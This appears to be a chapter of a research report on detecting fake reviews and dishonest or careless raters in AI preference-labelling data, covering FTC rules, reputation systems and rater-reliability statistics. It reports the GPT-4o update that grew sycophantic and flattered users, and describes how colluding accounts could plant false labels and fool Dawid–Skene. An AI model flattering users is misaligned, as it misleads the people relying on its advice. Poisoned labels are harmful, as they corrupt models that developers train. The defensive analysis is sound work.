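Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products that He and colleagues followed. Most of the deleted reviews had five stars, and on average they were longer and had more photos than those Amazon kept. This suggests that Amazon could recognise reviews that recruits had written to look convincing. The "verified purchase" label did not help identify them, since 98% of the deleted reviews and 96% of the rest had it. The deletions also came late, after more than 100 days on average and a median of 53, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. A developer that takes that long to find false labels may already have trained a model on them.

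Mayzlin and colleagues point out a weakness in detecting fake reviews by their wording. One research team paid Mechanical Turk workers to write fake hotel reviews and found that these described the hotel's layout less specifically than real guests' reviews did. But the workers had never visited the hotels, so this method may miss fake reviews written by hotel employees, who know the layout.

A newer approach to detecting fake reviews looks at which products share reviewers. One of the researchers behind it told Nautilus, a science magazine, that sellers have to buy fake reviews from a relatively small number of people, so the same reviewers appear under many of the products. The researchers say they can use this unusual clustering to identify, with high accuracy, which products have fake reviews.

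The method wouldn't work the same way in a pool of paid raters. If the platform assigns pairs at random, the pairs a person has rated don't show what that person wants to promote, so the developer has to look at which responses they chose. The method may be more useful for thumbs feedback, where a group of accounts asking about the same little-known company would stand out.

### What the law covers

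The FTC pursued fake reviews before it had a specific rule against them, as in a 2019 case over paid Amazon reviews of a weight-loss supplement. Its Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the agency can now sue in federal court for civil penalties of over $53,000 per violation. The rule bans fake reviews and payments that depend on a review being positive or negative. It also restricts undisclosed reviews by company insiders and the suppression of negative reviews.

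Enforcement started slowly. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't publicly name. On the same day, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025), the agency set aside an earlier settlement with an AI company because it had decided the company wasn't responsible for fake reviews.

In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees, offering free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and using bots to post comments. The FTC has since finalised a settlement. In May, the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised repair businesses that didn't exist and posted five-star reviews of them. Inside Privacy reports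 that the suit seeks civil penalties under the rule.

Shein's $100 million settlement is much larger, but it also covers late deliveries, poor customer service and claims about cotton, so it doesn't show what the review allegations alone would have cost. Calea Europeană's *Shein va plăti 100 de milioane de dolari* ("Shein will pay $100 million") reports that the complaint does cite the reviews rule. According to CBS News' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle federal claims*, the money will go to customers, and the proposed order bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews.

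The FTC's consumer review rule probably doesn't apply to private preference labels. DiResta's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Warning Letters Target A Digital Marketplace Cornerstone* quotes the rule's definition of a consumer review, which covers only evaluations "published to a website or platform" that exists at least partly to receive and display them. A contractor's click in a training file doesn't fit that definition, and neither does a thumbs rating that only the developer sees. Votes on a public comparison site are a less clear case, because the site publishes rankings and sometimes the vote records. A rater who cheats may still break a contract or another law, but a developer can't count on this rule to deter people from selling false labels.

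The rule's ban on suppressing criticism doesn't suit labelling either. A shop misleads its customers if it hides bad reviews and presents the rest as typical. Developers routinely discard labels and choose raters who agree with their researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This doesn't deceive shoppers, though it can narrow the range of opinions a model learns from.

### When honest feedback misleads

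Honest ratings can still be a poor guide to quality. The clearest example is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew. Its users could rate whatever they liked, as reviewers can, and there is no sign that they coordinated or lied, but OpenAI concluded that their feedback had probably helped make the model too agreeable.

In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an answer that praises the plan and press thumbs up that evening, but may not know for months whether the advice was good. In a case with a similar timing problem, the FTC alleged that the review platform Sitejabber gave its clients ratings from customers who hadn't yet received their purchases, which allowed the clients to present the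 ratings as coming from people who had.

According to OpenAI's second, more detailed account, the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI still considered thumbs data useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It didn't publish a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

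The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, and its small user trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will probably also do well in a trial that uses their ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so there were plenty of potential raters, but a larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

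OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and watched how people used it for the next two days. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for flattery, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good.

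## Do reputation systems work for raters?

A developer or a shopping site can score the people who supply ratings or goods, and give accounts with a good record more work or influence. This reputation score helps predict the quality of an account's next piece of work, and it discourages cheating by making the account worth keeping. *Reputation, feedback and trust in online platforms* distinguishes two corresponding problems in online markets. Buyers may not know how good something is, and they can't see whether the seller is making an effort, as when an Airbnb host skimps on cleaning between guests.

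A reputation score can measure a rater's quality accurately without motivating the rater to stay careful. For example, a careful rater who plans to quit tomorrow may have an accurate score but no longer has any reason to protect it.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

The best experimental evidence is about sellers. For *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with a vintage postcard dealer who had a net score of more than 2,000 positive ratings. The dealer put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the established name and the other under one of seven new names. The descriptions, shipping and service were the same for both.

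In the 198 pairs analysed, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more to the established name, though the data are compatible with anything from no premium to one of about 17%. The established name sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new names.

At an 8.1% premium, a seller needs about 12 sales to earn the price of one extra lot. A seller who expects to make fewer sales could gain more by keeping one buyer's money, sending nothing and starting again under a new name.

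Resnick and colleagues then gave three of the new names one or two negative comments saying that an item was not as described. Across 35 more pairs, a small sample, they found no effect on what buyers would pay. Buyers did have reason to care. On one day in 1999, eBay sellers with a short record and one earlier complaint got another bad or neutral rating in 2.5% of sales, compared with 0.7% for similar sellers with a clean record. Buyers apparently didn't use this information, but a labelling platform can avoid the problem by using scores automatically when it assigns work.

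### Why scores drift upwards

Sellers on eBay received negative feedback only about 1% of the time, so most records looked alike. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines how this happens on a large online labour market, where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Better work could explain some of that rise, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. They estimate that more than half of the overall rise came from employers lowering their standards.

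The platform had also begun asking employers for private ratings that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars. Ten months later, the platform started to publish averages of the private ratings, in batches that hid who had given which rating. The private ratings immediately began to rise, while the written comments changed little. Freelancers couldn't retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify, so the most likely explanation is that employers didn't want to harm the freelancers' prospects. This also explains why inflation continues. Once most people have five stars, a four-star rating does more harm than it used to, and employers become reluctant to give that too.

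Reviewers who grade raters' work may feel the same pressure, particularly if they are contractors themselves and know that someone could lose a job over a low grade.

### Approval rates on Mechanical Turk

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker's main score is the approval rate, the share of past submissions that buyers accepted. Researchers commonly admit only workers with at least 95% approval. This filter can let bad workers through because buyers approve a lot of bad work. If 40% of a worker's submissions are useless but buyers reject only one useless submission in ten, the worker's approval rate is 96%. *A panel for lemons* (2019), which draws on five studies with 1,875 workers, warns that this positivity bias can make the score less informative.

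Filtering workers by approval rate worked well in the early 2010s, but more recent results are poor. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (2025) compared three groups totaling more than 1,300 participants. Workers with approval rates of 95% or more and workers admitted without any filter both missed many attention checks and tended to give the same answer to question after question. "Master" workers, whom Amazon selects for high performance, almost never missed a check.

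Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, used 27 pairs of statements with opposite meanings. People who agree that they are talkative, for example, should tend to disagree that they are quiet. Most pairs showed this pattern on the recruitment platforms Connect and Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, however, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite in over 96% of the pairs. Recruiting only productive workers with high approval ratings didn't fix the problem.

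Mechanical Turk may not matter for much longer. Prolific, a competitor, reports in *MTurk's closure marks the end of an era* that Mechanical Turk is closing. But any platform that counts the absence of complaints as good work is likely to have the same problem. The Master workers' results suggest that selection can work when the platform uses better information than the approval rate, although the comparison doesn't show which part of Amazon's selection made the difference.

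### Scores that fake accounts can't raise

Some reputation systems let accounts vouch for one another, so a person with many accounts may be able to raise their own score by vouching for themselves. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful score can rule this out if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of links between accounts and not on which accounts they are.

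Suppose four people vouch for Ruth, and nobody vouches for Max. Max then opens four fake accounts that all vouch for him. Ruth and Max now have identical positions in two identical groups, so a symmetric formula has to give them the same score. If Ruth had the highest score on the site, Max now shares it. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, presents a stronger version of the theorem, in which symmetric scores fail even if an attacker may add only one fake account.

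A reputation system can resist fake accounts by treating some accounts differently from the start. Suppose the platform trusts Ruth with a strength of 3, and Ruth trusts Max with a strength of 1. A maximum-flow score measures how much trust can reach an account from the platform if no link can carry more than its strength. Max's score is 1, because all the trust he receives comes through Ruth's link to him. A thousand fake accounts vouching for him wouldn't change it, since no trust from the platform reaches them except through Max.

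Max may still be able to improve his ranking by cutting off the trust he passes to a rival. PathRank, which scores accounts by their shortest path from a trusted account, also prevents this, because Max can only push down accounts whose shortest path runs through him, and those already rank below him.

A reputation system that starts from trusted accounts can still be manipulated if its formula is badly chosen. EigenTrust, which adapts Google's PageRank, in effect sends a random walker from trusted accounts along the links and scores each account by how often the walker visits. Fake accounts can raise their owner's score by linking back to the owner, which makes the walker return more often. In simulations in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007), 50 fake accounts more than doubled an attacker's score.

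Voting can also be unsafe even when individual scores are safe. Max can pass his score of 1 to each of his fakes, because the formula calculates the flow to each account separately. If every account with a score of 1 gets a vote, he can have a thousand votes. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues therefore argue in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that a system should limit the total that an attacker's accounts gain. A platform that collects labels needs this kind of limit because it is concerned with the attacker's combined influence.

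### How Solidago limits the total

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does limit the total. It has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one they would recommend more widely. This task is close to preference labelling. The system uses a generalised Bradley–Terry model to turn each person's comparisons into scores.

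Volunteers start with a trust of 1 if they have an email address from an organisation that doesn't hand out addresses freely, such as the World Health Organization. Everyone else starts at 0 but can gain trust when other users vouch for them. Each user has a fixed amount of trust to divide among the people they vouch for, and the system divides it as if they had vouched for five more people. A fully trusted user who vouches for one newcomer gives that person a trust of 0.8/6, or about 0.13. Vouching for ten newcomers gives each 0.8/15, or about 0.05.

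The factor of 0.8 applies each time trust passes from one account to the next, and no account's trust can exceed 1. Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the rest of the network, because 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. A corrupt user with a trust of 1 could therefore create at most four full votes, however many fake accounts they opened.

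Tournesol's users also wanted untrusted accounts to have some influence. For each video, the system allows 2 votes plus 10% of the raters' combined trust to raise the weight of accounts with little or no trust. If 30 fully trusted people and 1,000 untrusted accounts publicly rate a video, the allowance is 5 votes, so each untrusted account gets 0.005 of a vote. With only ten untrusted accounts, each gets half a vote. This protects popular videos well, but untrusted accounts have all the influence on a video that no trusted user has rated, much as a few false labels can dominate a subject that honest raters rarely cover.

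A developer could use a similar rule to combine labels from vetted contractors with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from product users. But a Tournesol user's trust score depends on who they are and who vouches for them, and careless comparisons don't lower it.

### Making accounts earn their influence

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, propose a method, the influence limiter, that does depend on the quality of the ratings. They designed it for sites that predict what a particular user, the target, will like. It works as follows:

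1. Each new account receives a small starting balance.
2. When the account rates an item, the system changes its prediction for the target, but only so far that the worst possible error would use up the account's balance.
3. The target later rates the same item.
4. If the account's rating made the prediction more accurate, its balance grows. If it made the prediction worse, the balance shrinks.

To limit the total damage from n fake accounts to c, the system gives each account a starting balance of c/n. No account can then do more harm than c/n plus the good it has already done.

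A simplified version with invented numbers shows how slowly influence grows. Suppose the system should limit the total damage from 100 fake accounts to one unit, the largest possible error on one item. Each account starts with a balance of 0.01, which gives it 1% of full influence. The system gives each item a 50% chance of pleasing the target, and a rating at full influence would move this to 75% or 25%. If errors are squared, a correct rating raises the balance by about 19% and a wrong one lowers it by about 31%. An account that is right 75% of the time typically needs about 130 ratings to reach full influence. One that guesses at random loses about 10% of its balance with each rating.

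Protecting against 200 fake accounts instead of 100 would add only about 20 ratings to the wait, because the balance grows by a percentage each time. In general, the information that the system discards from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami prove that no method can avoid this loss, since an honest newcomer and a lucky guesser look the same at first. No useful system of this kind can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore honest raters entirely. Even the best reputation system needs a limit on how many accounts a person can open.

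The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might still give ratings that seem harmless now but distort the system's later predictions about other items.

### A guarantee for every honest group

The influence limiter protects one target at a time, or a group that receives identical recommendations. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a guarantee for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict and most accounts are malicious.

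In one version, the system repeatedly offers a user an item, such as a restaurant or a film. If the user accepts, they learn whether it was worth it and report the result. The system keeps a table of the probabilities of accepting each combination of user and item, all starting at 100%. After each report, a learning algorithm makes small changes to the whole table, "cutting" some combinations and "joining" others. Because the changes are small, the system can gradually separate groups with different tastes without knowing in advance who belongs to which.

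Christiano compares the result with what an honest group could have earned if its members had known from the start which items were good for them:

group's payoff ≥ best possible payoff − O(ρ × ∛(N × T²))

Here N is the number of users and items, T is the number of offers, ρ is the most that one offer can gain or lose, and O(…) hides a constant factor. With eight times as many offers per account, the maximum average loss per offer halves. The size of the community makes no difference if the share of honest accounts stays the same. But if only a tenth of the accounts are honest, the limit on each honest user's loss is ten times what it would be if everyone were honest.

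The theorem assumes that accounts can't impersonate one another, but it doesn't require one account per person. Each additional fake account can therefore make the honest users worse off. The system guarantees that a group does well if its members follow the rules, but not that honesty is each user's best strategy.

Christiano's system is hard to use for preference labels for two reasons. Its users learn the payoff from each choice, while a paid rater gains nothing from a good answer and may never learn whether it helped anyone. The system can also make different recommendations to different groups, whereas a developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine the groups' preferences.

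### When nobody learns the right answer

The influence limiter also requires the target's later rating, and most preference labels have no equivalent. The closest substitute is for a trusted researcher to label some of the same pairs. If the researcher checks 2% of a rater's work, the rater would have to label 6,500 pairs to get the 130 ratings in the earlier example checked, which would take about 540 hours at 12 comparisons an hour. The limit on damage would apply only to the checked pairs.

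Most raters probably don't stay that long. The figures for NVIDIA's 2025 dataset work out at roughly 20 to 30 labels per person. A vendor that keeps records across many projects could learn much more about each rater than a single client can.

A cheaper option is to reward raters for agreeing with the group. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes this for groups of AI agents that decide what to include in a shared knowledge base. An agent's score rises when its vote matches the final decision and falls when it doesn't. Newcomers have a fixed minimum weight, and a cap prevents any agent from dominating.

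In Johnson's simulations with 100 agents, 82.6% of the entries the full system accepted were correct under moderate adversity, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote. Under more difficult conditions, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points of precision in the two settings. Hiding votes until everyone had voted, so that agents couldn't copy one another, contributed more than 8 points in both. Johnson knew which entries were correct, but on a question of taste, a developer could measure only whether raters agree, which isn't always a sign of good work.

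### Good records that go bad

A long record of good work can also hide later cheating. A rater with 1,000 approved tasks who then submits 50 useless ones still has a lifetime approval rate of 95.2%, even if the platform rejects all 50. A score covering only the last 100 tasks would fall to 50%. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied displays each freelancer's score for the past six months more prominently than the lifetime score, presumably for this reason. Scores based on shorter records change faster when a rater's work gets worse, but they are noisier, and one bad week lowers an honest rater's score more.

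A recent score doesn't help much against a rater who lies only on a few chosen pairs. The influence limiter allows this too, because it counts useful ratings on any subject towards the balance. A rater could earn influence by judging hundreds of poems and recipes honestly, then use that influence to favour one company. The rater would have done no net harm by the system's measure, but the developer might care much more about the company than about the recipes. Keeping a separate balance for each subject would prevent this, but every honest rater would have to start again on each new subject.

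After an account is sold, its reputation score no longer predicts quality, because it describes the seller's work rather than the buyer's. The score may still discourage the buyer from cheating, as with rented accounts. A buyer who wants to plant false labels has less reason to care about the score, and would pay most for an account whose labels the developer no longer checks. Random checks on all accounts, even the best ones, would make such purchases less useful.

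The most trusted accounts are the most valuable to an attacker. In Traupman's simulations, fake accounts created by a member of EigenTrust's trusted starting group scored about nine times as high as those created by an outsider.

### What honest newcomers and minorities lose

These protections reduce newcomers' influence and sometimes the amount of work they get. Paying newcomers in full while giving their labels less weight would shift most of this burden to the developer, which is also the one that benefits. The developer would still lose useful information from people who join for only a few hours, who may include the specialists it most needs for an unusual subject.

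Raters with minority views can lose influence permanently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer gentle ones, and that this difference determines their votes on a fifth of pairs, while everyone agrees on the rest. If a rater's score is the share of their votes that match the majority, the first group scores 100% and the second 80%. Weighting votes by these scores raises the majority's share of the vote on disputed pairs from 60% to about 65%, although everyone has answered honestly. A platform that admits only raters with scores of at least 85% would exclude the minority, and the remaining raters would appear to agree completely.

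Solidago's trust scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether a person agrees with others. A developer could also score raters only on pairs where one answer is clearly worse, such as a wrong sum or an answer to a different question. This would show whether raters were paying attention without penalising their tastes, but not whether they were honest about pairs on which tastes differ.

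## Can statistics tell a careless or dishonest rater from one who disagrees?

If one of two answers contains a wrong sum, a rater who prefers it has probably made a mistake. A developer that knows the right answer can count such mistakes, but for most pairs it has no answer key. Several statistical methods use only the labels to estimate how reliable each rater is. They can work well on questions that have a right answer, but on questions of taste most of them count disagreement as error.

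### How Dawid–Skene works without an answer key

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often people made errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method has four steps:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses to estimate that rater's error rates.
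3. Work out the true labels again, giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose Ivy, Jon, Kim and Lee label the same ten pairs, and one answer in each pair contains a wrong sum. All four agree on four pairs. Lee is the only one to disagree on three pairs, and Kim is the only one to disagree on another. On the last two pairs, Ivy and Jon choose one answer while Kim and Lee choose the other.

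The majority vote settles eight pairs, and the two ties start at 50–50. Counting a tie as half a match, Ivy and Jon each match the first guess on nine pairs, Kim on eight and Lee on six. Someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to choose the right answer as the wrong one. On the tied pairs, Ivy and Jon's answer gets 9 × 9 = 81 points, and Kim and Lee's gets 4 × 1.5 = 6. The odds are now 13.5 to 1 in favor of Ivy and Jon's answer, which is a 93% chance of being right. The method then uses that figure to recalculate everyone's accuracy.

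| Round | Chance that Ivy and Jon are right on the ties | Ivy's and Jon's accuracy | Kim's accuracy | Lee's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Second | 93% | 98% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 100% | 100% | 70% | 50% |

The method estimates that Ivy and Jon never err and that Lee clicks at random. Ten pairs are little evidence for such strong conclusions, which depend heavily on Ivy and Jon never having disagreed. The result would be the same if they had both copied their answers from the same chatbot.

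For simplicity, the example gives each rater a single accuracy figure. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true label, so it can detect someone who tends to click the left-hand answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3:

chance that the true label is k ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × …

Here π(k) is how common label k is overall, and each θ(k) is one rater's chance of giving the label they gave if k were true. An extension called GLAD also estimates how easy each item is. It sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^−αβ), where α is the rater's ability and β is the item's easiness. A rater with ability 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, but 60% of the time on one with easiness 0.2. Mistakes on hard items therefore lower a rater's estimated ability less than mistakes on easy ones.

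*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which each item received three, five or seven votes. Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting, and about three points more accurate when no raters were adversarial. The simulation favoured Dawid–Skene because every item had a true label and the simulated raters made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes.

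### Adding reliability to the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid–Skene needs several raters for each item, but developers often have only one or two labels per pair. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, can combine evidence from different pairs that share an item. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter η for each rater. If p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B, then:

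P(rater chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

If η is 1, this is the usual model. If η is 0.5, the rater chooses A half the time whatever the scores are, so their labels have no effect. If η is 0, the rater tends to choose the worse answer, and the model reverses their labels. For a score gap of 1, where p is 73%, a rater with η of 0.9 chooses A about 68% of the time. The model estimates the scores and the reliabilities together.

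The researchers tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons by 624 people, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. The texts came from 491 documents with known reading levels. With the best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The raters were fairly good, which left less room for improvement.

Crowd-BT's advantage over the ordinary model was larger in simulations with worse raters. When the average rater was right two thirds of the time, it ordered 87% of pairs correctly, against 80% for the ordinary model. But when the average rater was right only a third of the time, it got 11% right, nearly reversing the true ranking. Its starting estimates had treated all the raters as good. Starting instead from each rater's results on five pairs with known answers raised the figure to 90%.

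### When a minority looks careless

Whether agreement is a fair test of raters depends on what the labels are for. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, it makes sense if raters stand in for the developer's own judgement or report facts, but not if the developer wants to know what a population prefers or if the raters are supposed to have the authority to decide how the model behaves.

Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer is plainly better and everyone chooses it. In the other 50, one answer is short and the other is detailed. Six raters always choose the short answer and four always choose the detailed one. Dawid–Skene would treat the short answers as correct and estimate that the six are 100% accurate and the four are 50% accurate. Someone who clicked at random on all 100 pairs would also score about 50%, even though the four read everything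 and answered honestly.

If all 100 pairs were about length, the four's estimated accuracy would be zero, even lower than a random clicker's, and the method would count each of their votes for a detailed answer as evidence for the short one.

A developer could tell these four from random clickers by checking how often raters agree with one another. The four always do, while two random clickers agree on only about half the pairs. A developer who looks only at a single reliability score for each rater would miss this pattern.

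*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found a similar problem when it applied Dawid–Skene to DICES, a collection of real safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and pushed the estimated labels towards "unsafe". The paper notes that this shows only that the estimates differ from the raw vote counts, not that the raw counts are right.

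Newer methods for preference labels can make the same assumption. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for handling conflicting labels, including those on controversial or subjective topics. The method estimates how reliable each rater is, but still assumes that every pair has one hidden true preference.

### When colluders look reliable

Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT also assume that raters make mistakes independently. A person with several accounts can exploit this assumption even on questions that have a right answer.

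Suppose seven accounts label the same pairs. Four belong to honest raters, who each choose the right answer 75% of the time. One person runs the other three and always chooses the longer answer, which is right half the time. The three accounts need only one honest vote to form a majority, so they match the majority on about 84% of pairs, while each honest rater matches it on only 66%.

Dawid–Skene then gives more weight to the three accounts. Even when all four honest raters oppose them, it puts the odds that the colluders are right at about ten to one. In later rounds, it comes to rate the three accounts as perfectly accurate. The honest raters look like random clickers because they agree with those accounts half the time.

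The three accounts' perfect agreement is suspicious, since two honest raters in this example agree on only 62.5% of pairs. But colluders can disagree occasionally to hide their connection, and honest people with the same tastes or training may also agree unusually often. Testing raters on a handful of pairs with known answers is a better check here, because the colluders would score about 50% and the honest raters about 75%.

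### Asking the same rater twice

A platform can avoid punishing unusual tastes by comparing a rater's choices with their own earlier ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose such a self-consistency check in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The platform shows a rater some of the same pairs again and counts how often they make the same choice. Someone who likes detailed answers should still like them the second time.

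In the researchers' model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. (This η differs from the one in Crowd-BT, because it measures effort rather than agreement with a true preference.) Even careful raters sometimes change their minds, which the model represents with a number δ:

chance of repeating a choice = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.2, a rater who is always careful repeats 90% of their choices, one who is careful half the time repeats 70%, and one who clicks at random repeats 50%.

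Liu and colleagues compare this with having an expert label some of the same pairs. The chance that the rater agrees with the expert is 1/2 + ηc/2, where c measures how strongly their preferences align. Suppose 84% of people would choose the same answer on each pair, and the expert is typical of them. Then c is about 0.46, and a careful rater agrees with the expert only 73% of the time. Because this rate is closer to the 50% expected from random clicking, the platform would need about three times as many expert checks as repeated pairs to estimate η equally well.

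Liu and colleagues calculate that, for three of the four preference datasets they analysed, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to identify insufficient effort with reasonable confidence. A developer that can afford this might as well pay the experts to label the data. Using repeated pairs required fewer checks under a wide range of assumed values of δ, especially in datasets with many close calls.

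The model's main weakness is that it assumes careless raters click at random. A high score shows that a rater's choices are stable, but careless and dishonest raters can make stable choices too. Someone who always picks the longer answer will repeat every choice. So will someone who always clicks the left-hand answer, unless the platform swaps the answers the second time. A rater who copies a chatbot may also pass if the chatbot usually gives the same verdict, and so may one who consistently lies in favour of a company.

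Raters may also recognise a repeated pair and remember what they chose. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a pair and its repeat. They also recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 job. But at that rate, a rater who labels only 30 pairs, roughly the average in NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, would see about two repeats. The platform would have to repeat more than half of that rater's pairs to reach the recommended minimum.

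Honest raters can fail the check too, because they have no stable opinion on some questions. One person in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A rater's scores for near-identical exchanges in that dataset differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

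Consistency also doesn't show that raters understand a question the same way. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass a consistency check, even if the developer meant "informative".

### Response times

Response time is another sign of effort that doesn't depend on whether the rater agrees with anyone else. A rater who repeatedly chooses between two 400-word answers within ten seconds almost certainly isn't reading both.

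A single fast choice is much weaker evidence of carelessness. A careful rater can immediately reject an answer that is blank or in the wrong language, and will probably be faster on a pair they have seen before. A fair minimum time would depend on the length of the answers and how obvious the choice is. Even that would miss careless raters who wait before clicking and dishonest raters who read everything and then lie.

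### Comparing labels with an outside signal

In *Data Reliability Scoring*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead check a whole set of reports against other information related to the truth. For example, an insurer could compare drivers' reports with imperfect data from devices in their cars. For preference labels, a developer might compare the labels with a record of which answer each user later copied into a document.

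If a rater labels honestly, this outside signal should look different for pairs labelled A and pairs labelled B. If the rater clicks at random, both groups contain the same mixture and the signal looks the same in each. The researchers measure the difference with a "Gram determinant score". They represent the signal for each label as an arrow and calculate the squared volume of the shape that the arrows span. For two labels, the shape is a parallelogram, and false labels usually make it thinner. The score is the product of two factors:

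score = det(PᵀP) × det(Q)²

P describes how the signal depends on the truth, and Q describes how often the rater reports each true label as each possible label. The factor from P is the same for all reports about the same truth, so the developer can rank the reports without knowing P. If both labels are equally common and a share e of each is false, the score falls to (1 − 2e)² of its honest value. That is 64% when 10% of the labels are false, and 0 when half are. But if all the labels are false, the score is as high as if they were all true, so the developer needs another way to rule out complete reversal.

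The researchers tested the score on simulated data and on image labels that they corrupted in six ways. The score fell as the share of false labels rose. They also applied it to official US employment figures, with tax receipts as the outside signal. The first release scored 3.5 million, the first revision 24.9 million and the final version 33.9 million. They caution that officials may have used tax records to make the revisions, so the signal may not be an independent check.

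None of these tests used preference labels. In principle, the "truth" could be a rater's own honest opinion, so the method wouldn't require raters to agree. But the guarantees apply to comparisons between different reports about the same truth. Two honest raters with different tastes have different truths, and the one whose tastes are closer to the signal would probably score higher. If most users copy short answers, a rater who honestly prefers detailed ones could look unreliable again.

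### What filtering does to real data

Some public preference data contains many plain mistakes. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's 2022 HH dataset with the choices of eight reward models that did well on a public benchmark. The human label matched none of the models' choices on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three of them on another 18.7%. Together, these pairs make up more than a quarter of the dataset. The share was about 39% for harmlessness comparisons and 21% for helpfulness comparisons.

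A human label can be right even when few reward models agree with it, so Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the pairs. The three could also mark both answers as good or both as bad, and had to explain their decisions. Where both the eight reward models and a majority of the three rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mistakes. In one pair whose label all eight models rejected, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred the answer that suggested asking the dog.

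When the three new raters disagreed among themselves, by contrast, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to mistakes and 94% to subjective questions or to different criteria and standards. The sample was small, but these percentages suggest that a filter that removes every disputed pair would mostly remove differences of judgement. In many harmlessness comparisons, the original raters also had to choose between two bad answers.

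Yeh and colleagues then trained one model on an automatically cleaned version of the dataset and another on the original. GPT-4 judged the first model's answers to be at least as good as the second's 77% of the time. This is some evidence that cleaning helped, although the figure includes ties. The comparison doesn't show whether the cleaning also removed legitimate minority preferences.

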